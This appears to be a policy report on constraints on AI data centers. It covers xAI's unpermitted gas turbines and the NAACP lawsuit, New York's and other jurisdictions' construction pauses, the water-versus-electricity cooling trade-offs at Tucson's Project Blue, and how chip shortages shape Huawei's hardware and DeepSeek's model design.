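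Mississippi eventually issued a permit in March 2026, but it was for a different plant, with 41 permanent turbines and a capacity of 1.2 GW. By then Colossus 2 was already running on about 20 turbines, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* reports that on July 30 the state let 13 of the temporary turbines run past the 12-month limit because supply problems had delayed their replacements. The same order requires xAI to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. The company has since shut down 11, according to the Clarke County Tribune.

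Power was very probably the binding limit at Southaven. xAI kept adding temporary generators for a year despite considerable legal risk, which would be hard to explain if it had been short of chips. The company could bypass the grid, but it still had to wait for permanent turbines.

### The fight over the permits

The Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a major new source of pollution. In areas that meet federal air standards, a plant of this kind counts as major if it could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. A permit would have required the best available pollution controls. The NAACP says that only the 14 smaller turbines had the catalytic equipment that removes nitrogen oxides. The other 13 provided 313 of the 495 MW.

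The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP. Ozone levels in the county already exceeded the federal standard. Residents have brought a separate class action over the noise, which they say makes them lose sleep and lowers the value of their homes.

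Much of the legal argument concerns the word "mobile". According to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is 100 feet long. The NAACP argues that mobile sources are those that pollute while they move, like cars and trains. It cites a federal rule under which a turbine is stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if it sits on a vehicle. It also points out that Mississippi's list of exemptions has none for temporary equipment. The case for xAI is that it asked the responsible agency, received a written answer and relied on it. The company also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that the Constitution doesn't allow private groups to enforce the Clean Air Act through such lawsuits.

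The federal government took xAI's side in June. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (Department of Justice, 2026) argued that enforcing federal law is the executive's job, so the government could end the suit whatever the NAACP wanted. In an attached declaration, the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated that the military depends on Grok, xAI's model, and that Grok helped US forces direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the campaign against Iran. Mississippi's governor added that shutting down the turbines would harm the state's economy.

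Judge Debra Brown rejected both attempts to end the case. On October 19 she refused the government's request but let it join the suit (The Dispute Index, *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit*, 2026). On October 30 she refused xAI's motion. She accepted that the state agency had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but held that the court didn't have to follow that view (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). She wrote that the turbines are not mobile sources under the rules Mississippi had adopted.

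That removes xAI's main defense, but Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't decide whether the company broke the law. xAI has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the suit.

The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Even if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the total would be about $3.4 million a day. Idle equipment at OpenAI's Abilene site would cost about $8 billion a year for 1.2 GW. At that rate, idling 495 MW would cost about $9 million a day, so a developer considering only money might choose to pay the fine. The NAACP has also asked for an order to stop the turbines, which would be much more serious. The court had scheduled a hearing on a preliminary order for August 24 but postponed it, according to the investment platform Webull. By the time the court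 makes a final ruling, xAI may have replaced the temporary turbines with permitted ones.

### New York stops issuing permits

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide pause on large data centers in the US. It covers new or expanded sites that could draw 50 MW or more, unless the state had already declared their permit applications complete. Colossus 1, at 140 MW, would have been well over the threshold.

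The order stops the state from issuing discretionary environmental permits, which officials have some freedom to refuse. It doesn't cover local permits. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists the exemptions, which include sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. Empire AI, a research consortium, and quantum computing facilities are also exempt.

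Hochul has described the pause as lasting up to a year. But Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline and runs until the Department of Public Service finishes a study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

Hochul wrote in the order that data centers threaten to "hike up utility bills, deplete our natural resources" and create uncertainty. The state also lacks basic information. In *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026), Fengqi You, an energy engineer at Cornell, said that getting reliable data on energy and water use would be the hardest part.

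In June, the legislature passed a bill that went further than Hochul's pause. It would impose a one-year pause that applies to data centers of 20 MW or more, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. It would also require large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. The bill is on hold during Hochul's pause, as Burns (2026) reports in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*.

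By May 2026, requests to connect data centers to New York's grid totaled nearly 12 GW, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*. That is more than a third of the state's peak demand, though many of the requests may be speculative, as they were in Ohio. The total is also a poor measure of the pause's effect, because projects can wait for permits and grid connections at the same time. A project that is three years from a connection may not be delayed at all by a year without permits. The pause most affects projects that have power available and lack only a permit.

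The frontier developer Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would build data centers in New York and Texas. The order doesn't affect the New York site if its application was complete by July.

New York may end up encouraging some of what happened in Memphis. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that the state is considering whether to make data centers pay more for grid power or supply their own. You's warning to Randolph was that on-site generation could worsen air pollution unless the state also regulates the energy source.

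### Pauses spread, and Ireland's experience

Oregon followed in October 2026. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes the request, which came after a ban on projects involving state land, as a de facto moratorium. The same month, a senator in Virginia, which has far more data centers than New York, proposed a three-year statewide pause.

Cities and counties have acted faster than states. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. Most of these pauses are temporary, to give officials time to write standards. Korolov cites a tracker that lists 127 US jurisdictions with moratoriums, in addition to New York State. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count of more than 530 local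 laws, but that includes restrictions short of a pause.

At least 75 US projects worth a combined $130 billion or so were blocked or delayed from January to March 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures reported by Korolov. That is roughly as much as in all of 2025. At Abilene's cost of more than $40 billion for 1.2 GW, $130 billion would pay for almost 4 GW, compared with the nearly 6 GW that came online worldwide in 2025. This comparison probably overstates the losses, because the count treats a three-month delay the same as a cancellation, and developers may have built some of the blocked projects in other counties.

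Ireland has had restrictions for much longer. In 2021 its energy regulator told the grid operator to judge new data centers by their location and whether they could generate their own electricity. The operator then effectively closed the Dublin area to new data center connections until about 2028. Yet according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, data centers' electricity use rose from about 4 TWh in 2021 to about 7 TWh in 2024, and their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% to 22%.

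Most of that growth came from sites that already had connection agreements and were still adding servers. A pause on new approvals can therefore take years to slow growth in computing.

Ireland ended the pause in December 2025, when its regulator set conditions for new data centers. A large new data center must provide generation or storage that matches its demand, on site or nearby, and must eventually cover 80% of its annual use with new Irish renewable power. If New York and the counties do the same, developers will be able to build again, but at higher cost and under tighter conditions.

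### Where the building goes

Nobody has followed the blocked American projects closely enough to know what share moved. Indirect evidence suggests that local rules have mostly moved construction elsewhere so far. Construction worldwide set a record in 2025, and the largest AI sites kept doubling in size every ten months while local restrictions multiplied. Training sites are the easiest to move, and developers had already been putting them in states with quick grid connections. Korolov reports that one project in Louisiana is planned to reach 5 GW.

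A developer can also change regulators by moving only part of a project a short distance. xAI kept Colossus 2 in Tennessee but put its turbines a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, under that state's regulator. It may have had other reasons for choosing Southaven, but the choice let it install 27 turbines in under five months.

Relocation may get harder, though. Opposition tends to appear where the data centers are, so places that welcome displaced projects may later restrict them too. Korolov cites a survey in which 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their area, up from 42% a year earlier. If most of the counties with spare grid capacity introduced pauses, the pauses would start to reduce how much gets built overall.

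Developers could then look abroad, and the Gulf states are an obvious choice. They have plenty of gas and sunshine, and their governments can supply land, money and approval together. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the US announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners planned to use 1 GW. xAI later announced a 500 MW site in Saudi Arabia. Energy is unlikely to be the binding limit on such projects, because they also need advanced American chips, which US companies can't export there without the US government's permission.

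The 2026 Iran war showed that data centers are also at risk of attack. After the US and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, Iran retaliated across the Gulf. Amazon Web Services reported that drones had struck two of its data centers in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. A developer can restart a training run elsewhere from its last save, but it can't quickly replace the building and the chips. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, a 1 GW site would hold more than $33 billion of property. Grok's role in the same war, as the Pentagon describes it, also gives an enemy a military reason to attack data centers. This risk makes the Gulf a weaker substitute for American sites than its energy supply alone would suggest.

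### Moving the servers doesn't always escape the law

A data center rule applies to a place. If xAI moves a turbine from Tennessee to Mississippi, a different regulator decides whether it may run. AI safety laws usually apply to the developer or to the market where it offers its models.

New York has both kinds of law. Executive Order 62 doesn't affect a data center in Texas, but the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, covers large developers whose frontier models operate in New York, even if the models were trained elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act similarly applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company or its servers are.

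A developer that moves from New York to Louisiana or Abu Dhabi to get power keeps its safety obligations in New York as long as it still serves customers there. It could escape them only by giving up the New York market, which would cost most frontier developers far more than a delayed data center. Local pauses that push developers elsewhere in the US therefore mostly leave AI within the reach of safety law.

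Critics of local rules have a better case about moves abroad. An American court can still fine a company with offices and customers in the US, but inspectors may find it harder to examine a site in another country. A foreign government might also demand access to the chips or the models on them. And a law that covers only models offered in a particular market may not reach a model that the developer uses internally or offers only elsewhere.

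### Pausing data centers to slow AI

Most local pauses are about electricity bills, water and noise. Some politicians want a pause because they think AI is developing faster than society can make it safe. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers, arguing that democracy needed time to catch up. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill, which has not passed, to stop construction until Congress passes protections covering safety, workers and the environment.

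The safety argument is that frontier models need rapidly growing amounts of compute, and therefore new data centers, so models should improve more slowly if construction stops. Researchers would have longer to learn how to test and control them, and legislators longer to write rules. Data centers are also easy to find. An inspector can see a gigawatt site from the road, while a change to a training method may leave no visible trace outside the company.

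A pause that held every AI developer to its current power supply, with no way to build elsewhere, might delay progress by roughly nine months for each year it lasted. Each developer's compute would still grow by about 40% a year as it replaced old chips, instead of quadrupling, so it would take a year to make the progress that now takes about three months. The real delay would be smaller, because this estimate ignores better training methods, which would let developers get more from the same compute.

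Actual pauses are much less complete. Construction takes a year or more, so a one-year halt to new projects could end before it had much effect on the capacity coming online. A pause in one county or state would be weakened further because it mostly gives developers a reason to build in the next one. A national pause would prevent that, but projects could still go abroad. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tried to address this by including a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without comparable protections. In countries that depend on American chips, the ban would slow AI development more than the construction pause would. It would have little effect on developers in China, which has its own chip industry.

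Critics also warn of a rush to build when a pause ends. Developers could keep buying land, designing sites and ordering equipment during the pause, then build everything at once. In the calculation above, a one-year pause would leave a developer with about a third of the compute it would otherwise have had, so catching up immediately would mean an almost threefold jump. That is less than a normal year's growth, so it would not be especially alarming. After three years the gap would be about 23-fold, and closing it suddenly could leave safety researchers very little chance to study the models in between.

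A jump that large is unlikely, because developers would still have to wait years for transformers and gas plants. Chipmakers would also probably cut production or find other buyers if their customers had nowhere to install the chips. The danger of a rush is therefore greatest if the pause covers only the final construction permits while developers continue to stockpile everything else.

A pause would be more useful for safety if it ended when developers or governments had met a safety condition. New York's pause ends when officials finish an environmental study, which won't cover whether the models are safe. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is better designed in this respect because it requires new protections before the pause ends, though Congress could satisfy it with weak ones.

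A pause would also make compute scarcer for safety work inside the companies. A developer that responded by cutting safety research could waste much of the extra time the pause provided. Advocates who want a pause for safety reasons have good reason to also ask for protected compute for safety work.

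## Tucson's Project Blue and the trade between water and electricity

In August 2025, Tucson, Arizona, tried to keep out a data center complex called Project Blue by refusing to annex its site and supply it with water. The complex is now under construction on the same land. Its developer switched to a cooling system that evaporates no water, which usually uses more electricity.

### The first water plan

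The developer, Beale Infrastructure, builds data centers for technology companies. It chose a 290-acre site just outside Tucson, and in June 2025 the county's supervisors voted 3-2 to sell it the land, according to AZPM's *Pima County approves $3.6 billion data center project near fairgrounds* (2025). The sale depended on Tucson annexing the site, after which the city's water utility would serve it.

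Beale planned to cool the computers with reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater. The table gives estimates from *Project Blue* (2025), a City of Tucson fact sheet. An acre-foot is about 1.23 million liters.

| | Power | Reclaimed water per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main site, first phase | 250–350 MW | 440 acre-feet (0.54 billion liters) |
| Main site, complete | 400–600 MW | 870 acre-feet (1.07 billion liters) |
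| Second site | 500–700 MW | 1,040 acre-feet (1.28 billion liters) |

Tucson had enough reclaimed water for Project Blue. Its two sites, once complete, would have used about 6% of a yearly supply of 32,000 acre-feet, and existing customers used only 11,000 to 14,000. The city put some of the rest to use by storing it underground or releasing it into the Santa Cruz River.

Beale also offered to spend $100 million on an 18-mile pipeline and a basin for refilling the aquifer. The first phase could have used drinking water for cooling for up to two years, until the pipeline opened. Beale promised to replace all the water it used by funding water projects or paying a charge. The City of Tucson's *Project Blue* web page estimates the charge at $750 per acre-foot, or about $330,000 a year for the first phase.

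On August 6 the council voted unanimously to end the negotiations and the annexation process, as the City of Tucson's *Motions Adopted Under Aug. 6, 2025, Study Session Item 8/Project Blue* (2025) records. Residents had objected to the secrecy as well as the water use, according to AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025). The Arizona Daily Star reported that two 2023 county memos named Amazon Web Services as the future operator, and that officials promised in one of them to keep the company's identity secret for up to five years. Critics also doubted that the city could enforce Beale's promises about water.

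### The same site with different cooling

The Arizona Daily Star reported that after the vote, Beale Infrastructure could drill wells, buy water from another supplier or cool the computers with air. The company cancelled the pipeline and called other cooling designs "a viable path". It said it hadn't prioritized them earlier because the city wanted to expand its reclaimed water system.

Six weeks after the vote, Beale Infrastructure (2025) announced an air-cooled, closed-loop design. It said the site would consume no other water for industrial cooling, which rules out a cooling tower.

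Beale didn't need the city's consent to continue. It told the county that the annexation condition protected Beale and that only Beale could waive it, the Arizona Daily Star reported. The land sale closed on December 24, according to AZ Luminaria's *Project Blue opponents sue Pima County over alleged open meeting law violations* (2026).

Three weeks earlier, state regulators had voted 4-1 to approve a ten-year electricity contract with the local utility, Tucson Electric Power (TEP). The Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC approves TEP energy supply agreement* (2025) lists the contract's terms, including minimum monthly bills and a gradual increase in demand over 18 months. The developer must pay for any infrastructure that serves only its site. Rachel Walden, who cast the only vote against the contract, wanted it to be longer, with tougher penalties for leaving early. The state's attorney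 general later announced that she planned to appeal. Her office had argued that the contract let TEP and the developer set their own rate (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Plans to Appeal ACC Decision*).

Beale may have lost its first customer because of the new design. Three unnamed sources told the Arizona Daily Star that Amazon had withdrawn because its operations weren't compatible with air cooling, and that Beale was negotiating with Meta. Beale had never publicly confirmed Amazon's role.

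The site still needs some water, which will come from two wells. The state approved them in January 2026, according to the Arizona Daily Star, or in May, according to the law firm Gammage & Burnham. The permits allow up to 96.5 acre-feet a year (about 326,000 liters a day) for drinking and fire suppression, according to KGUN9's *Well permits disclose how Project Blue will get its water*. A large office building averages about 68,000 liters a day, based on figures that Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) compiled for the Pacific Institute, a water research group, in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* The site may use much less than the permits allow, but the maximum is more than a fifth of what the first phase would have taken under the original plan, and it is groundwater instead of treated wastewater.

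Site work was under way by April 2026 (Schutte, 2026, *Site Work Begins at Project Blue Data Center Near Houghton and I-10*). In July, a local recycling business stopped supplying water to the construction crews after a public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*). By December, crews had drilled the wells, and Beale said it could complete the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*).

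### Why evaporating water saves electricity

A liter of water absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat as it evaporates. A data center can therefore remove a lot of heat with water, pumps and fans. In the simplest evaporative systems, warm air passes over wet pads, cools as the water evaporates, and then cools the servers. Larger sites often use cooling towers instead.

Air cooling gets harder in hot weather because a dry cooler can't bring its liquid below the temperature of the outside air. Evaporation can cool water further, especially in dry air, reaching about 21°C when the air is at 40°C and 15% humidity. If the servers need colder liquid than a dry cooler can supply, the operator has to run a chiller. Its compressor moves heat from the cool loop to the hotter air outside, and it uses more electricity as the temperature difference grows. Cooling therefore uses the most electricity on the same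 afternoons when homes run their air conditioners. Evaporation saves the most electricity in deserts, where water is usually scarcest.

Closed-loop liquid cooling can use either a cooling tower or a dry cooler. If the racks accept coolant at 45°C, like the Nvidia Rubin hardware that ITIF describes, a dry cooler is often enough without a chiller. But Tucson's summer afternoons can pass 40°C, which leaves little difference between the air and coolant temperatures.

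Hybrid systems use dry cooling most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather. Laudisio, Cotran and colleagues, analysts at S&P Global Ratings, report that companies are choosing hybrid systems for new data centers built only for generative AI because the systems cost less. Project Blue's first design probably also relied on outside air for much of the year. If the first phase had run constantly at 286 MW, the amount in the TEP contract, evaporating its entire yearly water allocation would have removed only about 15% of its heat.

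### What the new design costs

Beale switched to air cooling but kept the 286 MW contract. If the site uses all of that power under either design, air cooling leaves less of it for the computers but doesn't increase generation or the water that power plants use.

Beale hasn't published the efficiency of either design, so any estimate of the loss is rough. Laudisio and colleagues cite IEA estimates that cooling takes about 7% of the energy at an efficient large data center and more than 30% at less efficient ones. If cooling would have taken 7% with water and air cooling doubles that, the extra cooling would need 20 MW, enough to run about 9,400 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

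Beale could instead keep all the computers and buy the extra 20 MW, if TEP would sell it. The site would use about 175 million kWh more electricity a year but avoid withdrawing 543 million liters of water for cooling. Cooley and Shimabuku found that a typical data center consumes 74% of the water it withdraws, so the site would consume about 400 million liters less. The table compares this saving with the water needed to generate the extra electricity. The first two rates come from ITIF and the third from LBNL.

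| Source of electricity | Liters per kWh | Extra water at power plants | Net effect of air cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar-heavy California grid | 0.49 | 90 million liters | Saves 310 million |
| Average US fossil and nuclear plants | 1.78 | 310 million liters | Saves 90 million |
| US average, including hydropower | 4.52 | 790 million liters | Uses 390 million more |

The last row's rate is probably too high for Tucson, because reservoirs in a few other regions account for much of the national average. TEP plans to supply the site from existing plants and new clean energy projects already in development, so the right rate is more likely between those in the first two rows. If so, the new design saves water overall as long as the cooling is fairly efficient. The saving disappears once air cooling adds 9% to the site's electricity use at the second row's rate, or 32% at California's.

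The Michigan study by Alston and colleagues found a much larger saving because its water-cooled design consumed far more water per kilowatt-hour than Project Blue's first plan.

Even if total water use falls only slightly, Tucson may benefit, because some of the power plants may draw on other water sources. But the city lost a pipeline that could have let a nearby waste facility replace up to 306 acre-feet of drinking water a year with reclaimed water, more than three times the maximum that Beale's wells can pump. Whether residents are better off depends partly on whether Beale would have kept its promises.

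### Dry places and the hottest days

Cooley and Shimabuku collected water figures for 65 data centers around the world, mostly from company reports. Average withdrawals ranged from about 1,000 to 15 million liters a day, with a median of about 460,000. The sources didn't give the sites' sizes or consistently identify their cooling systems, so the figures can't show how much of this range comes from design.

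About two-thirds of US data centers built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited by Cooley and Shimabuku. Worldwide, Laudisio and colleagues put 43% of 9,055 data centers in such areas. Water stress measures demand relative to renewable supply, so a high score doesn't mean that a town is about to run out of water. These figures suggest that developers haven't been avoiding water-stressed areas. Laudisio and colleagues say that land, power and network connections usually matter more to developers than water does.

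The price of water gives developers little reason to move. Laudisio and colleagues cite an average price of $5.56 per 1,000 gallons for US commercial users in 2023. At that price, all the water for Project Blue's first phase would have cost about $800,000 a year.

Peak demand puts a further burden on town water systems. Cooley and Shimabuku report that a data center's peak daily demand can be 3 to 30 times its average, while a hospital's is usually less than 3 times. Project Blue's first phase, as originally planned, would have used an average of about 1.5 million liters a day, but it would have needed roughly 10 million on a hot day if evaporation had to remove all its heat. Much of the capacity needed for that day would go unused for the rest of the year.

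Hybrid cooling can make this mismatch worse. It cuts water use on mild days but may still need a lot on the hottest ones, so the utility sells less water yet has to maintain almost as much capacity. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* warns that residents can end up paying for the upgrades.

### Better rules or the right to refuse

ITIF, a think tank that favors building AI infrastructure, argues that better technology and state regulation can solve the water problem. It notes that data centers account for less than 1% of US water consumption, even including the water used to generate their electricity. It wants states to set limits on water use and let operators decide how to meet them. Large projects would also have to report their peak demand and go through a review of the local watershed.

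ITIF opposes rules that require or ban a particular technology. Laudisio and colleagues report that Southern Nevada has such a rule, which bans evaporative cooling in all new developments. A ban is easy to enforce, but it excludes some hybrid systems that use little water. A limit on yearly consumption would allow them, though it would need a separate limit for peak days.

The Water Foundation wants communities to be able to block projects and developers to pay the full cost of the water infrastructure they need. It also supports temporary pauses while towns work out their rules. It counts 20 US projects that developers cancelled after local campaigns in the first quarter of 2026, although many of those campaigns also had objections unrelated to water. Cooley and Shimabuku mainly ask for open decisions and better data, including monthly consumption and daily peaks.

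All three want much more disclosure, so they mainly disagree about whether a town should be able to refuse a project that meets a reasonable water standard. ITIF is right that the technology was available for Project Blue, since Beale had a new design within six weeks. But Beale adopted it only after the city refused the first one, which supports the Water Foundation's case for local power. A clear limit on water use at the start might have produced the same design without the fight, though it wouldn't have satisfied residents who objected to the secrecy or didn't want a data center at all.

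Tucson's authority was also limited. The city could refuse to supply water, but the county controlled the land and the state controlled the wells. A local veto works much better if the developer can't get water elsewhere.

### What water changed in Tucson

The city's refusal changed Project Blue's cooling and possibly its operator, but water limits didn't stop the project or move it. The refusal may also have delayed the project, since the first phase was originally due to open as early as 2027. But the search for a new operator or ordinary construction problems could also explain the later date.

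Tucson had enough reclaimed water, so the limit was the city's permission to use it. After Beale switched to air cooling, electricity became the clearer limit on the site's size. Anything beyond 286 MW needs a second agreement with TEP and another vote by state regulators. TEP has confirmed that the developer would pay for any new renewable generation it needs beyond that amount, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Vice Chair Myers pushes back on data center Green New Deal commitment* (2025).

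The effect on AI is harder to judge. The city's fact sheet describes cloud services as the main use of data centers, but an operator could use the site for cloud services, AI or both. If the site does run AI, air cooling would probably reduce its computing by a modest share, unless the cooling is much less efficient than in the estimate above.

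## DeepSeek, Huawei and model design under a chip shortage

The effect of a single shortage on developers' decisions is easier to see in China than in the US, where developers often face several shortages at once. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast Chinese buildout of power generation that could help the country narrow its gap with the US. But China lacks advanced AI chips because US export controls restrict sales of the chips and the machines that make them.

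Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has responded to the chip shortage by linking large numbers of weaker chips together, which takes more electricity. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run), has instead designed its models to need less computing and memory.

### Power without enough chips

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on the roofs and calculated how much heat it could remove. They concluded that four buildings could hold 286 MW of computers. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Three of the buildings were running by November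 2026, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model.

Together these chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 14 times as much.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the computers now draw 170 MW, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The table compares this with Nvidia's chips, using the power figures used earlier for the 100 MW site and counting a Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s.

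| Chips | Power per H100-equivalent, before cooling | H100-equivalents in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 0.86 kW | 117,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.07 kW | 93,000 |
| Huawei chips now at Horinger | 2.1 kW | 48,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950, planned for Horinger in 2028 | 3.6 kW | 27,000 |

Horinger therefore uses about two and a half times as much power as Blackwell chips would for the same computing. The last row comes from Epoch AI's projection for the site's next building and is much less certain. The Ascend 950 may look worse than the 910C because Huawei is relying more on Chinese factories. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, while the 950 has smaller processors that a Chinese factory can make with fewer defects.

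Huawei can afford this inefficiency. Blackwell chips could do Horinger's computing with about 100 MW less power. At the average American household price, that power would cost about $140 million a year, compared with an estimated $6.4 billion to build the site.

Some of Horinger's racks may also be empty, which would fit a chip shortage. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the rack space there is in use, based on a reported figure for the surrounding district. But that figure includes other data centers, and some vacancy is normal.

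Production figures are much stronger evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. At the rates in the table, Huawei's entire 2026 output would need only about 2 to 3 GW before cooling, at most about a tenth of the growth that PJM expects from data centers by 2030. More power plants would therefore help Huawei very little unless it also had more chips.

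The main limit on Huawei's chip production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories can supply enough HBM for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Huawei makes up the rest with slower memory, smuggled HBM and a stockpile of foreign HBM that Chinese firms built before US controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, but it also expects Chinese memory production to grow so quickly that by 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips will start to matter more than the lack of memory.

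A change in American policy could ease the shortage much sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power that it could not produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

### Linking more chips together

Large models run on many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. If the connections are slow, the chips sit idle waiting for data. Nvidia joins 72 chips in a single rack with fast copper links. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 racks, using optical links between racks. Huawei planned to start shipping a system of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026.

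A bigger system combines the computing power and memory of many weak chips. But it needs more switches and optical equipment, which take up space, use power and break down. Nvidia has less reason to accept those drawbacks because its chips are strong enough that most of the heavy communication can stay inside one rack. In Huawei's largest system, messages between distant chips have to cross shared links that can become congested, so performance depends heavily on how well the software arranges the work.

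Huawei's software is still a weak point. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

Inference has moved to Chinese chips more easily than training has. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1-Flash model on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Some developers may be catching up on training too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

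### How DeepSeek's models save compute and memory

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes each token layer by layer, multiplying it by parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A conventional "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts divides most of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small router picks a few experts for each token.

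V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters in its main network. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's technical report, the model uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. For a request with *N*<sub>in</sub> input tokens and *N*<sub>out</sub> output tokens, the computation is therefore about:

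$$C \approx 2\,(N_{in} \times 8 \times 10^{9} + N_{out} \times 16 \times 10^{9})$$

Suppose a coding agent reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000. This takes about 1.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations. A dense model with 552 billion parameters would need 1.1 × 10<sup>17</sup>, or 68 times as many. Neither figure includes attention, the work of relating tokens to one another.

This model needs less computation to read a token than to write one because, unusually, most input tokens pass through only the first 20 of its 40 layers. The upper layers use stored information about the input, computed from the output of layer 20. This nearly halves the computation for reading, which suits agents because they read long files and tool results but often write little.

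A mixture of experts saves much less memory than computation, because the chips have to hold every expert in memory. At one byte per parameter, the main network takes 552 GB, so it needs at least five chips with 128 GB each. Huawei's large systems suit such models fairly well, since they can spread the experts over many chips. DeepSeek put another 196 billion parameters in a lookup table that can stay in a server's ordinary memory, which leaves more HBM free.

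The model's other large use of memory is the key-value cache, which stores numbers computed for each token in a conversation so that the model doesn't have to recompute them when it processes later tokens. DeepSeek shrinks this cache by merging neighboring tokens into one entry, letting several layers share the same entries, and storing each number in fewer bits. The main cache for V4.1-Flash takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 GB for a million tokens. With the design of DeepSeek's first model, it would take 437 times as much, or 389 GB. A cache of that size would fill three 128 GB chips. One such chip could hold more than 140 of the new million-token caches if it held nothing else.

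Sparse attention reduces the work of reading the cache. Ordinary attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total work. V4.1-Flash uses a low-compute scoring step to select 512 cache entries, then applies full attention only to those and the most recent tokens. In the upper half of the network, one layer scans the whole text and picks about 16,000 candidates, and the layers after it search only among them. When the text grows from about 4,000 tokens to a million, the computation for each new token rises by only a quarter.

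Low-precision arithmetic saves memory and computation by using shorter numbers. A four-bit number has only 16 possible values, so rounding errors are large. DeepSeek limits their effect by giving each group of 16 numbers in the cache a shared scale, and by applying the same rounding during the last stage of training so that the model adapts to it. Four-bit storage nearly halves the main cache compared with eight-bit storage.

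### Did the shortage cause these designs?

DeepSeek had a reason to economize. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that the company "cannot buy the compute it needs". One detail in DeepSeek's technical report also suggests that hardware supply affected the design. For the scoring step in sparse attention, DeepSeek chose a four-bit format that runs on many kinds of chips, although other formats were more accurate in its own tests. A developer with plenty of Nvidia chips would have had less reason to accept the lower accuracy.

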